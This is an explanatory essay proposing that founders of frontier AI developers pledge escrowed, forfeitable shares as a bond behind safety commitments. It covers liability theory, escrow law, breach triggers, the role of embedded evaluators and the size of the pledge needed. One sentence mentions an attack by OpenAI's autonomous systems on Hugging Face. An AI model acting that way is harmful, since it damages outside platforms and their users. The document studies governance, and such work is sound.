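# Escrowed or Forfeitable Equity as a Safety Bond for AI Developers

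## Why shares are proposed as a safety bond

A forfeitable equity bond is a stake of company shares, or of rights to shares, that the holder loses if the company breaks a stated safety commitment. The holder, or pledgor, would be a founder, employee or investor in a frontier developer, one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commitment might be to run certain tests before releasing a model, or to stop training a model that shows a dangerous ability. If the company keeps its promise, the pledgor eventually gets the shares back. As of December 2026 no frontier developer appears to have posted such a bond, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on comparison with other devices, starting from the weakness of developers' current promises.

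### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own policy, interprets the results and decides whether it has complied. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, ranks such voluntary commitments lowest in its sample for institutional design, partly because no outside body can impose consequences when a company falls short.

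A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can therefore change it. Anthropic dropped a guarantee about new model releases and explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in *Adapting financial regulation’s institutional model*). The explanation has some merit. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. But the paper also found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. A company under that much pressure, with nobody to enforce its promise, will probably break it just when it matters.

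An actor makes a commitment, on the definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by binding itself so that going back is either impossible or costs it a good deal. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Measured against this, a published safety policy is a thin sort of commitment, since the main cost of going back on it is embarrassment. A bond adds a cost. In the general sense used here, a bond is an asset that someone puts at risk in advance and loses on failing to perform, much as a tenant loses a deposit. (The tradeable loans that investors also call bonds are a different thing.)

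Courts can also impose a cost, but only up to what the defendant owns. A party is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. If care costs x, an accident has probability p(x), which falls as care rises, and the loss is L, then the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer who owns only y, less than L, and is liable regardless of fault minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care, or none if y is low enough. Such parties also enter dangerous businesses that they would avoid if they had to bear the whole loss. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. The problem is milder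 under a negligence rule, because an injurer who takes proper care then owes nothing.

The harms that people fear from frontier AI developers are larger than the developers' wealth. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) illustrates the scale with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's market value on 20 November 2026 was about $1.1 trillion, roughly a fifteenth of the pandemic figure, and victims cannot collect a company's market value after a catastrophe. Limited liability also protects shareholders, who generally lose only their shares if the company goes bankrupt. The rest of the loss falls on other people. *Of Equitable Liability* (Valaquenta) lists tort claimants, workers, taxpayers and future generations among them. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that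 after-the-fact liability alone is inadequate for governing frontier AI.

An equity bond would not lift either cap, because shares in a ruined company cannot pay for the harm that ruined it. The bond would change what triggers the loss. The pledgor would lose the shares when the company breaks the commitment, which may happen long before any harm, or without any, while the shares are still worth a great deal.

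### Shares, options and the ways to lose them

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It carries a claim on whatever value remains after the company has paid its debts, and usually a vote. Employees of young technology companies mostly receive rights to shares rather than shares themselves. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price set when the option is granted. Anthropic's employees held options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). With the share at $83, such an option is worth about $80 to someone who can use it. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share, free of charge, once certain conditions are met, usually a period of service. A profit participation unit, which OpenAI long gave its staff in place of ordinary stock, is a contractual claim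 on a slice of future profits, and its holder has only the rights that the contract grants.

Vesting is the schedule by which an employee or founder earns such awards outright. Many schedules start with a "cliff", a minimum stay before the first portion vests. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires* (2025) reports that OpenAI shortened its cliff from the customary twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, so that new employees would take risks without worrying about dismissal before their first shares vested. That reasoning lends some support to using stock as a safety bond, because it assumes that people act differently when they might lose equity. But the threat of losing equity may make people careful to protect their jobs rather than careful about safety.

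Equity can be taken away through forfeiture or clawback. Forfeiture, which bankers call malus, cancels pay or shares that the company has awarded but that have not yet vested or reached the holder. Clawback recovers what the holder already has, which is harder in practice and alarms employees more. In 2024, for example, when OpenAI's exit paperwork was found to threaten vested equity, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never used the clause and would remove it, Business Insider reported.

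Escrow offers a way around the difficulty of recovering shares. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes it as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. Under an equity bond, the third party would hold the pledged shares and release or transfer them under written instructions. Those instructions would depend on a trigger, an event defined in advance that causes forfeiture. The third party could then transfer even fully vested shares without anyone having to recover them from the pledgor.

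### Why stock, and how much of it there is

Insiders at AI companies keep most of their wealth in stock, so the threat of losing it would matter to them. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, each of its seven co-founders sold about 3.38 million shares for some $280 million and kept a holding worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. To post a $2 billion bond in cash, a co-founder would have had to sell about seven times as many shares. At the offering price of $83, pledging 24 million shares, a tenth of the holding, would have put the same amount at risk without selling any. The pledge would also have left the company's cash available for computing, salaries and safety research.

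The stake also grows with the business. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that investors paid $58.90 a share in the spring of 2026, adjusted for a later share split. At that price, those 24 million shares would have been worth about $1.4 billion. By the listing they were worth $2 billion, and nobody would have had to add to the deposit. This matters because the temptation to break a safety commitment is likely to grow with success too. Patell and Guest worry that a sum that looks enormous today could look trivial to whoever first has very powerful AI. Shares partly address that worry, which a fixed deposit does not, so long as their price keeps up with the gains from cheating.

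One drawback of using stock is that it already gives its holders an incentive to want fast growth. *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* argues that employees who judge whether a model is dangerous should not have this incentive. The reply is that evaluators who own as much equity as their colleagues send a costly signal when they recommend something that lowers its value. A safety bond leaves the incentive in place and adds a penalty to counter it. Whether the penalty outweighs the incentive depends on its size and on how likely the pledgor thinks detection is.

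At Anthropic, at least, there are enough shares to pledge. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that after the offering the co-founders owned between 237 million and 241 million shares each, worth about $142 billion in total at $85 a share. The company's October filing had shown a slightly wider range, from 231.8 million for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Lichtenberg puts the seven stakes together at roughly a tenth of the company. All seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. They also control 50.1% of the shareholder votes, so they are obvious candidates to put up shares for a bond, which would give the people with the most say over the company something to lose. But a bond that covered only the founders would not put outside investors' shares at risk, and those investors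 own far more of the company's value. Amazon and Google alone hold about $316 billion.

Employees make up the other large group. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a combined $232 billion for about 5,300 people. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) shows the calculation, which adds about 1.77 billion shares under options to 1.03 billion under restricted stock units and multiplies the sum by $83. The total is before tax and before the roughly $5 billion employees must pay to exercise their options. It includes unvested awards but excludes shares that employees already own outright.

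Dividing by headcount gives an average of about $43.9 million per employee, but hardly anyone holds close to that amount. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 early ones had more than $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) puts at least 400 early hires in the top group. Either way, close to half the staff or more hold less than a quarter of the average. A bond that took the same number of shares from everyone would take a negligible part of some employees' wealth and most of the savings of others.

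### Neighbouring devices and existing proposals

Several other arrangements also put money behind safety. A cash bond puts a fixed sum at risk, which the pledgor must provide upfront. Insurance pays victims and moves the loss to an insurer, whereas an equity bond leaves the loss with the pledgor and need not pay victims anything. Only a public authority with the legal power to do so can impose a fine, and the fine usually falls on the company, not on named people. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses the Windfall Clause, a promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits from AI. The clause therefore takes effect when a developer succeeds, not when it breaks a safety rule.

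No published proposal appears to specify the share class, trigger, judge and amount for an AI company's forfeitable equity bond. Some work on the economics of judgment-proof parties comes close. Shavell's 1986 paper considers compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability that reaches a company's owners, safety regulation and criminal penalties, but not bonds. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that these two remedies can improve decisions about risk but may also shut out parties with few assets. Valaquenta lists bonding among earlier answers to the judgment-proof problem, but as one that addresses only part of it.

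Most proposals written for AI put somebody else's money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds that a developer would sell to outside investors, with the proceeds held as collateral in a separate legal entity. Regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence. Investors who took on the risk for a return would bear the loss, and they could influence the developer only through the price they charge. Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a developer could not, with each firm's contribution based on how risky it is, which would give rivals a reason to watch one another. This would make more money available than any founder could pledge, but it would not put the personal holdings of the people in charge at risk.

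Patell and Guest come closest to a design for forfeitable escrow, though theirs is for governments. The United States would hand money, other assets or computing power to a third party, and would get them back only if it did not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations. They call the idea speculative and identify three difficulties, all of which apply to companies in some form. One is that a deposit large enough to deter may be too large for anyone to agree to. Another is that a state with very powerful AI might take the assets back by force. A company is unlikely to do that, but Bova and colleagues relay a milder version of this concern, that a firm with windfall profits could gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

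The remaining difficulty is deciding when to return the assets. If the date is fixed, the depositor can keep the promise until then, collect the assets, and break it the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, such as AI chips held in a foreign jurisdiction and operated remotely by the United States, so that the deposit need never end. Shares might work similarly, since an owner can in principle keep voting them while someone else has custody. But a founder who can never sell the shares loses much of their value, and would want to know the terms of release before signing.

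## From deposit to release or forfeiture

Suppose a founder with a holding like those of Anthropic's co-founders pledges a tenth of it, 24 million shares worth about $2 billion, for four years. The terms described here are illustrative and combine arrangements that people already use for other purposes.

The founder needs to make her promise to an outside party that has the right to object if she or the company tries to take it back. This secured party might be a charity, a compensation fund or a public body. The founder and the company might promise it that the company will run a named set of tests before releasing any model above a stated size. They would sign a second agreement with a bank or trust company, the escrow agent, specifying which documents require the agent to return the shares and which require it to hand them over.

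### Putting the shares out of the founder's reach

Most listed shares exist only as entries in the records of brokers and custodians, so the founder could still sell hers unless the broker or custodian had agreed to refuse. Lenders who take shares as collateral have the same problem. Under Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have enacted, a lender gets "control" of shares in an account once the custodian agrees to follow the lender's instructions without the owner's further consent. Control generally puts the lender ahead of the owner's other creditors, which matters if the founder goes bankrupt.

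A safety bond would need a narrower version of this. A lender with control can normally have the shares sold once the borrower defaults, without going to court. If the bond's secured party could do the same, it could take $2 billion just by claiming a breach. The agent should therefore act only on a decision from whoever judges breaches, and would not investigate the facts itself. Escrow agents check that they have received the right document, and if they receive contradictory ones, they tend to hold the assets and ask a court what to do.

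Founders of small American companies have long put shares into escrow, because state regulators can insist on it. The model rule is NASAA's *Statement of Policy Regarding Promotional Shares* (2023). NASAA, the North American Securities Administrators Association, is the regulators' joint body, and its rule is aimed at shares that founders and other insiders ("promoters") got cheaply before the company sold stock to the public. A formula sets the deposit. If the promoters hold A shares, for which they paid C dollars in total, and the public will pay D dollars a share, then the promoters count as having fully paid for

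B = C / (0.85 × D)

shares, and may have to deposit the other A − B. In NASAA's sample calculation the promoters paid $100 for 100 shares and the public pays $10 for each. At 85% of the public price, $100 would have bought about 12 shares, so the other 88 go into escrow.

The agent returns the shares on a timetable. For a company with revenue of at least $500,000 and no auditor's warning that it might not survive, the agent releases nothing in the first year, 2.5% a quarter in the second and the rest in the third. Smaller companies wait two years for the first release and until the fifth year for the last. Someone must request the shares in writing, and the company must supply documents showing it has met the conditions. The agent keeps the records for three years and sends copies to the regulator on request.

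On the faster timetable, the founder with 24 million pledged shares would get back 600,000 a quarter during the second year and then 21.6 million more or less at once. That would revive the problem Patell and Guest raised about fixed dates, since she could behave until the big release and then stop. Equal instalments would be better, each released after a review of the period it covers. The agent should also wait a while after the period ends, because evidence arrives late. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, but the review concerned models as they stood on 15 July.

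NASAA also supplies a model contract for locking shares in without an escrow agent, and several of its terms would carry over to a safety bond. The holder may not sell the shares, pledge them for other debts or grant options on them. Shares she receives through a stock split fall under the same restrictions. She may give shares to her family, but the restrictions still apply. The company instructs its transfer agent, which keeps the register of shareholders, to refuse any forbidden transfer. The parties can change the contract only with the regulators' written approval, a requirement that developers' safety policies lack.

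The holder also keeps her votes, apart from one special vote on how to divide the proceeds of a sale or liquidation. A safety bond could do the same, and at Anthropic it would hardly matter who voted the deposited shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share, which has no claim on profits and belongs to a company they own together. Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026) reports that a founder remains a member of that company as long as she keeps 2% of the ordinary voting shares she held at the listing. She could forfeit nine tenths of her holding and still help decide how the controlling share votes. This makes a bond easier for founders to accept, but it also means that forfeiture would reduce their wealth and not their power.

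NASAA's rule is a limited precedent. Promoters must wait for their shares, and in a liquidation they receive nothing until public shareholders have recovered what they paid, but they do not forfeit anything. Some states also relax the rule. Washington State Legislature's *WAC 460-16A-205* confines it to shares issued in the last three years and lets the regulator demand escrow only for those above 25% of the total. The Texas State Securities Board's *Texas Administrative Code* lets the commissioner waive provisions for good cause. The model contract, which would not bind Anthropic, ends when the shares become "covered securities" under a 1996 federal law, a category that includes shares listed on the main national exchanges.

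The nearest precedent for actual forfeiture comes from blank-cheque companies, which raise money from the public and then look for a private business to merge with. The organiser, called the sponsor, typically gets about a fifth of the shares for almost nothing. At the merger, the sponsor often agrees to give up part of that stake unless the share price reaches a target. For example, the sponsor might lose a third of its shares unless the stock trades above $12.50 for 20 days out of any 30 within five years. Sponsors do lose shares under such terms, so the legal mechanism works. But the trigger is a public share price, so nobody has to judge whether the sponsor behaved well. The forfeited shares normally go back to the company, which cancels them and so increases the other shareholders' stakes. That benefit to the other shareholders is a reason not to copy this part of the design for safety.

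### A promise without escrow

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but no escrow backs the promise. The Associated Press valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. TechCrunch left their pledge out of its estimate of Anthropic's charitable commitments, which came to about $156 billion.

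This means that a founder who changed her mind would owe nobody anything, though it doesn't suggest that the founders are insincere. If she put the shares into escrow for a named charity and gave up the right to take them back, the charity could claim them whatever she later thought. A safety bond goes further by making the escrow agent's instructions depend on what the company does.

The founders might need the underwriters' permission to deposit shares before late 2027. Canelakes reports that their lock-up, the period after the listing in which they may not sell, runs for up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, though some shares may be released after about 180 days. Lock-ups often forbid pledging shares as well as selling them.

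### What counts as a breach

A sponsor's price target is easy to check because it doesn't depend on conduct. For an AI developer, the simplest trigger that doesn't depend on conduct would be forfeiture if the company's model causes more than a stated number of deaths or amount of damage. Outsiders can usually see that a disaster has happened, although they may argue for years about whose model caused it. But this trigger works badly for disasters that are unlikely in any one year. A developer that recklessly took a 2% annual chance of catastrophe for four years would have about a 92% chance of keeping its shares. In the other 8% of cases, the shares might be worth very little by the time the developer forfeited them.

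A trigger based on breaking a rule can act earlier, but it is hard to write a rule that the company cannot satisfy with minimal effort. In the Effective Altruism Forum post on self-regulation that quoted Anthropic's explanation, Mark also reports that OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time testing models before release. A founder who had promised only that the company would "run" certain tests would have forfeited nothing. The rule would have to state how long the tests last, who runs them and which result stops a release.

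It would also have to cover the right stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally but has not released, and a bond tied to release would not cover them.

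Then there is the possibility that the company changes the rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. If the founders had posted a bond that required Anthropic "to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy", they would have lost no shares, because Anthropic could comply perfectly well with the new version. To catch the rewrite, the trigger would have had to say something like this:

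> The pledgors forfeit the shares if, before 31 December 2029, the company trains or deploys a model when the attached policy, as it stands on the date of this agreement, requires a pause. A later version of the policy replaces the attached one only if the independent reviewer approves it in writing.

Under this wording the company can still rewrite its policy at any time, but the founders lose their shares only if the company then does something the old text forbade. Alternatively, weakening the policy could be a trigger, so that the founders forfeit their shares on the day the company publishes a laxer version. That would act sooner, but somebody would have to decide whether a revision that tightens some provisions and loosens others is weaker overall. Companies would also become reluctant to correct mistakes in their policies, and a field this young is bound to produce some. The frozen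 text with an outside reviewer seems better, and the reviewer's role has a precedent in the regulators' power over changes to NASAA's contract.

Anthropic explained the change by pointing to competitors, so its founders would surely have asked for an exception in case a rival moved ahead. A vague exception ("unless competitive conditions require otherwise") would be useless because it would always seem to apply. A tighter one might suspend the commitment only after the reviewer finds that another developer has deployed a model of the same capability without equivalent safeguards. Or the founders might agree to be bound only while the founders of, say, two rival companies have posted similar bonds. This second version fits Anthropic's position as Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which is that the company will slow down as part of an industry-wide arrangement but not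 alone. The drawback is that any one rival can release everybody by withdrawing.

### Who decides

The company's own board would be a poor judge of whether a founders' bond should be forfeited. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs the board. Both would lose shares if the bond were forfeited. They could recuse themselves, but the other directors would then have to decide whether the chair and the chief executive should each lose $2 billion.

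Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The company's prospectus gives the trust the general power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees would be more credible judges than the directors, at least on paper. However, Mowshowitz notes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If employees had also pledged shares, the people who could overrule the judge would be the ones with money at stake. A separate trust whose only task was to rule on the bond, and whose trustees no shareholder could remove, would avoid this.

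A court is harder to influence, because the pledgor cannot replace the judge. It can also order the company to produce documents and make its staff testify. But a lawsuit may take years, during which the company may train several more generations of models, and much of the evidence would be commercially secret or dangerous to publish. An arbitrator, a private judge whose authority comes from a contract, can hear such evidence in private and work to a deadline. Arbitrators have less power to compel evidence, so the company would have to agree in advance to open its records. An outside institution should choose the arbitrator, since someone who hopes for repeat business from the company may be inclined to favor it.

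Another possible judge is the self-regulatory organisation for AI developers that Mark's post proposes. It would be modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, and its board would have a seat for every member firm alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Such a body would understand the technology better than most judges. But rivals on the board would welcome a ruling against another company's founders, so only the independent directors should vote on a bond.

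### Whether evaluators could supply the facts

Whoever decides whether to release or forfeit the equity has to learn what happened inside the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and said their role would be, among other things, "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". A bond needs someone to do almost the same job. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company also said that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

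This is an improvement on METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. But evaluators who can publish their conclusions may still be unable to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

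A bond could still work if the evidence is redacted. The public would not see the evidence, but METR did, and the bond agreement could let evaluators show it to an arbitrator in confidence. The evaluators' contract with the company would have to include that permission from the start.

A harder problem is that informed people can disagree about the same evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how narrow the margins were. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97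 from one of the company's indicators. If $14 billion of founders' shares had depended on whether the factor had reached 2, each choice of indicator and method would have been worth disputing, and the company's staff would have made most of those choices before any evaluator arrived. A trigger based on an action, such as releasing a model without completing a test, leaves less room for such choices than one based on an estimate.

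OpenAI's programme would supply less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's internal alignment tests. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that the scopes are very narrow and that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that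 no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. A four-year bond needs someone watching for four years, and a breach could easily happen outside the training run or the six weeks that an assessor was there to study.

Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its evaluators cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, the evaluators may say so. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are tolerable for a research project, but under a bond they would let a company whose leaders stood to lose billions refuse to confirm what its own staff had said. The bond agreement could address this by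 letting the arbitrator treat a refusal to attest as evidence of a breach.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to relying on such evaluators at all, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at the AI companies, and that it has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports, but revocability is still a serious objection. If Anthropic can end the arrangement, it can do so just before a finding that would make the founders forfeit their shares. The remedy is to make the evaluators' access part of the commitment, so that ending it without a replacement counts as a breach.

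Funding is a further weakness, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A model in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) gives a reason not to pay evaluators out of the forfeited shares. In the model, private regulators choose whether to spend money on good detection, and AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to be safe. Suppose that good detection costs 1 and that companies behave safely only when the regulator has it. If regulators earn a reward g only for catching someone, a good regulator deters every company, catches nobody and ends up with −1. A bad regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing, so it ends up with 0, and regulators therefore choose to be bad. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they turn out to have missed something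 they should have found. A good regulator then earns g − 1. If every miss comes to light, a bad one earns 0, so regulators do better by choosing good detection as long as g is greater than 1. For a bond, this means paying evaluators a steady fee from a fund that the company cannot cut, and withholding the fee if it later emerges that they missed a breach they should have noticed.

On this evidence, embedded evaluators could supply many of the facts at Anthropic and fewer at OpenAI. They should serve as witnesses and leave the decision to an arbitrator, because employees would probably stop talking openly to an evaluator who could transfer $2 billion with a signature.

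### Wrong verdicts and hidden breaches

Breaches may be rare, and if they are, false findings can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that a company breaks its commitment in 5% of years, and that an annual review catches 80% of breaches but also wrongly finds a breach in 5% of the years without one. Each year, the chance of a correct finding is 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%, so more than half of all findings would be wrong. Over four years, a founder whose company never broke its commitment would have about a 19% chance of losing her shares, a risk few people would agree to take.

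Requiring a second reviewer to confirm the finding reduces the share of wrong findings to about 7% if the two make their errors independently, but they miss 36% of breaches, up from 20%. Two reviewers who read the same redacted files will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true improvement would be smaller. The agreement could also scale the loss to the offence. A developer might forfeit 1% of its pledged shares for missing a reporting deadline, and all of them only for deliberately releasing a model that had failed its tests.

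The threat of forfeiture also gives insiders a reason to keep quiet about breaches. If an employee with $10 million in stock had pledged a tenth of it, reporting a breach would cost her $1 million more than it would without the bond, and each colleague with a similar stake would lose as much. This is a strong argument for taking pledges only from founders and senior executives, who make the decisions the bond is supposed to influence, and leaving other staff free to report. If employees do pledge, anyone who reports a breach should get her own shares back at once, although colleagues who lose theirs may still resent her.

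Founders can also hide breaches, and the agreement could discourage this by reducing the forfeiture for breaches the company reports itself. Suppose a founder forfeits all 24 million shares if someone else uncovers a breach but only 6 million if the company reports it within 30 days. Hiding it then makes financial sense only if she thinks the chance of discovery is below 25%. Without the reduction, hiding it would make financial sense unless discovery were certain.

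### Where the forfeited shares go

Cancelling forfeited shares, the obvious option and the one blank-cheque companies use, passes their value to the remaining shareholders rather than destroying it.

Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares and forfeits 10, which are then cancelled. She now owns 10 of the remaining 90, or 11.1%, and the other holders' stake has risen from 80% to 88.9%. If the company is worth $900 before and after, each share rises from $9 to $10, so her stake falls from $180 to $100 and theirs rises from $720 to $800. The other holders gain $80 because she broke a safety commitment, and some of them may sit on the board or choose its members.

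If all holders pledge the same fraction of their shares, forfeiture doesn't penalize them. If everyone forfeits half, the founder owns 10 shares of 50 and the others own 40 of 50, so they still hold 20% and 80% of the company. In general, if every holder forfeits a fraction f of their shares, a holder who started with a fraction s of the company ends up with s(1 − f)/(1 − f) = s.

| What happens to the shares | Founder | Other holders | Outside recipient |
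|---|---|---|---|
| Before any forfeiture | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | none |
| Company cancels 10 of the founder's | 10 of 90 (11.1%) | 80 of 90 (88.9%) | none |
| Company cancels half of everyone's | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | none |
| Agent transfers 10 of the founder's to an outsider | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

If all seven Anthropic co-founders forfeited a tenth of their holdings, the company would cancel about 168 million shares, worth some $14 billion at $83 each. Nearly $13 billion of that would pass to the other shareholders, including Amazon and Google. Returning the shares to the company to hold or reissue has much the same effect, since the shareholders own the company. To avoid enriching them, the shares have to go to an outsider.

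The founders' giving pledge makes a charity a weak choice to receive forfeited shares at Anthropic. A founder who intends to give away 80% of 240 million shares expects to give 192 million and keep 48 million. If she forfeits 24 million to a charity, she can count them towards the 192 million, so she loses little except the choice of date and recipient. The agreement could say that the forfeited shares come out of the part she meant to keep, but the giving pledge is revocable, so she could give less later. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would be an even worse choice. It holds 846.8 million shares for charitable purposes, but Canelakes reports that the company wholly owns it, so a founder's forfeited shares would return to the company's control.

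A fund for victims of AI accidents would be less likely to overlap with a founder's existing plans, and it would put the money where it is most obviously needed. But a good trigger fires before there are any victims, so the fund would have to hold the money for claims that might never come. It would also have to sell the shares promptly, because they could be worth far less after a serious accident. The state could take the money whether or not there were victims. Forfeiture to the state would also be the strongest deterrent of the three, because hardly any founder would regard a payment to the Treasury as something she had wanted to make anyway. However, a government is also a customer and regulator of these companies. It might press for a finding of breach against a company that had annoyed it, or use a contract to make up a favoured company's loss.

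A victims' fund therefore looks like the best recipient, with the state entitled to whatever remains after a fixed period, perhaps twenty years. The recipient should have no part in choosing the arbitrator or paying the evaluators, because it would gain $2 billion each time they found that a founder's company had broken its commitments.

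## Whom a share pledge deters, and how much must be pledged

An Anthropic co-founder who forfeited 24 million shares would lose $2 billion and keep nine tenths of what she had. Whether that deters her depends on what she would gain by breaking the commitment and how likely she thinks forfeiture is.

### The break-even pledge

Suppose she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average value of her holding, and that a breach benefits her only by raising the share price. Let u be the fraction by which the breach raises the price, q the chance that it comes to light and costs her the pledged shares, and f the fraction of her holding that she has pledged. If she keeps the promise, her holding stays at its present value, which we can call 1. If she breaks it and gets away with it, she has 1 + u. If she doesn't get away with it, she keeps a fraction 1 − f of her shares at the higher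 price. On average, a breach leaves her with

(1 − q)(1 + u) + q(1 − f)(1 + u) = (1 − qf)(1 + u).

The breach does not pay if this is at most 1, which means that

f ≥ u / ((1 + u)q).

For example, if a breach would raise the price by 20% and has an even chance of leading to forfeiture, she must pledge at least a third of her holding. A pledge of a tenth would deter only breaches that raise the price by about 5% or less, which is less than ordinary market noise. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the share closed its second day of trading at $88.91, 7% above the offer price.

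Some breaches are too profitable for any pledge to deter. If a breach would double the share price and the chance of forfeiture, q, is 40%, the required pledge, f, is 125% of the holder's shares, which is more than the holder has. The largest price rise that a full pledge can deter is q/(1 − q).

| Chance of forfeiture after a breach | Pledge needed if the breach adds 5% | If it adds 20% | If it adds 100% | Largest gain a full pledge deters |
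|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 83% | impossible | 25% |
| 40% | 12% | 42% | impossible | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 6% | 21% | 63% | 400% |

The relevant price rise is the gap between the share price after a breach and the price if the promise is kept, so it includes any loss the breach avoids. If keeping the promise would leave the price a fraction c below what it would be after a breach, the condition simplifies to f ≥ c/q. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chief how a 90-day launch delay would affect computing bills, customer obligations and pay. The same exercise would give a rough value for c. If c were 5% and the chance of forfeiture were 50%, pledging a tenth of the shares would be enough.

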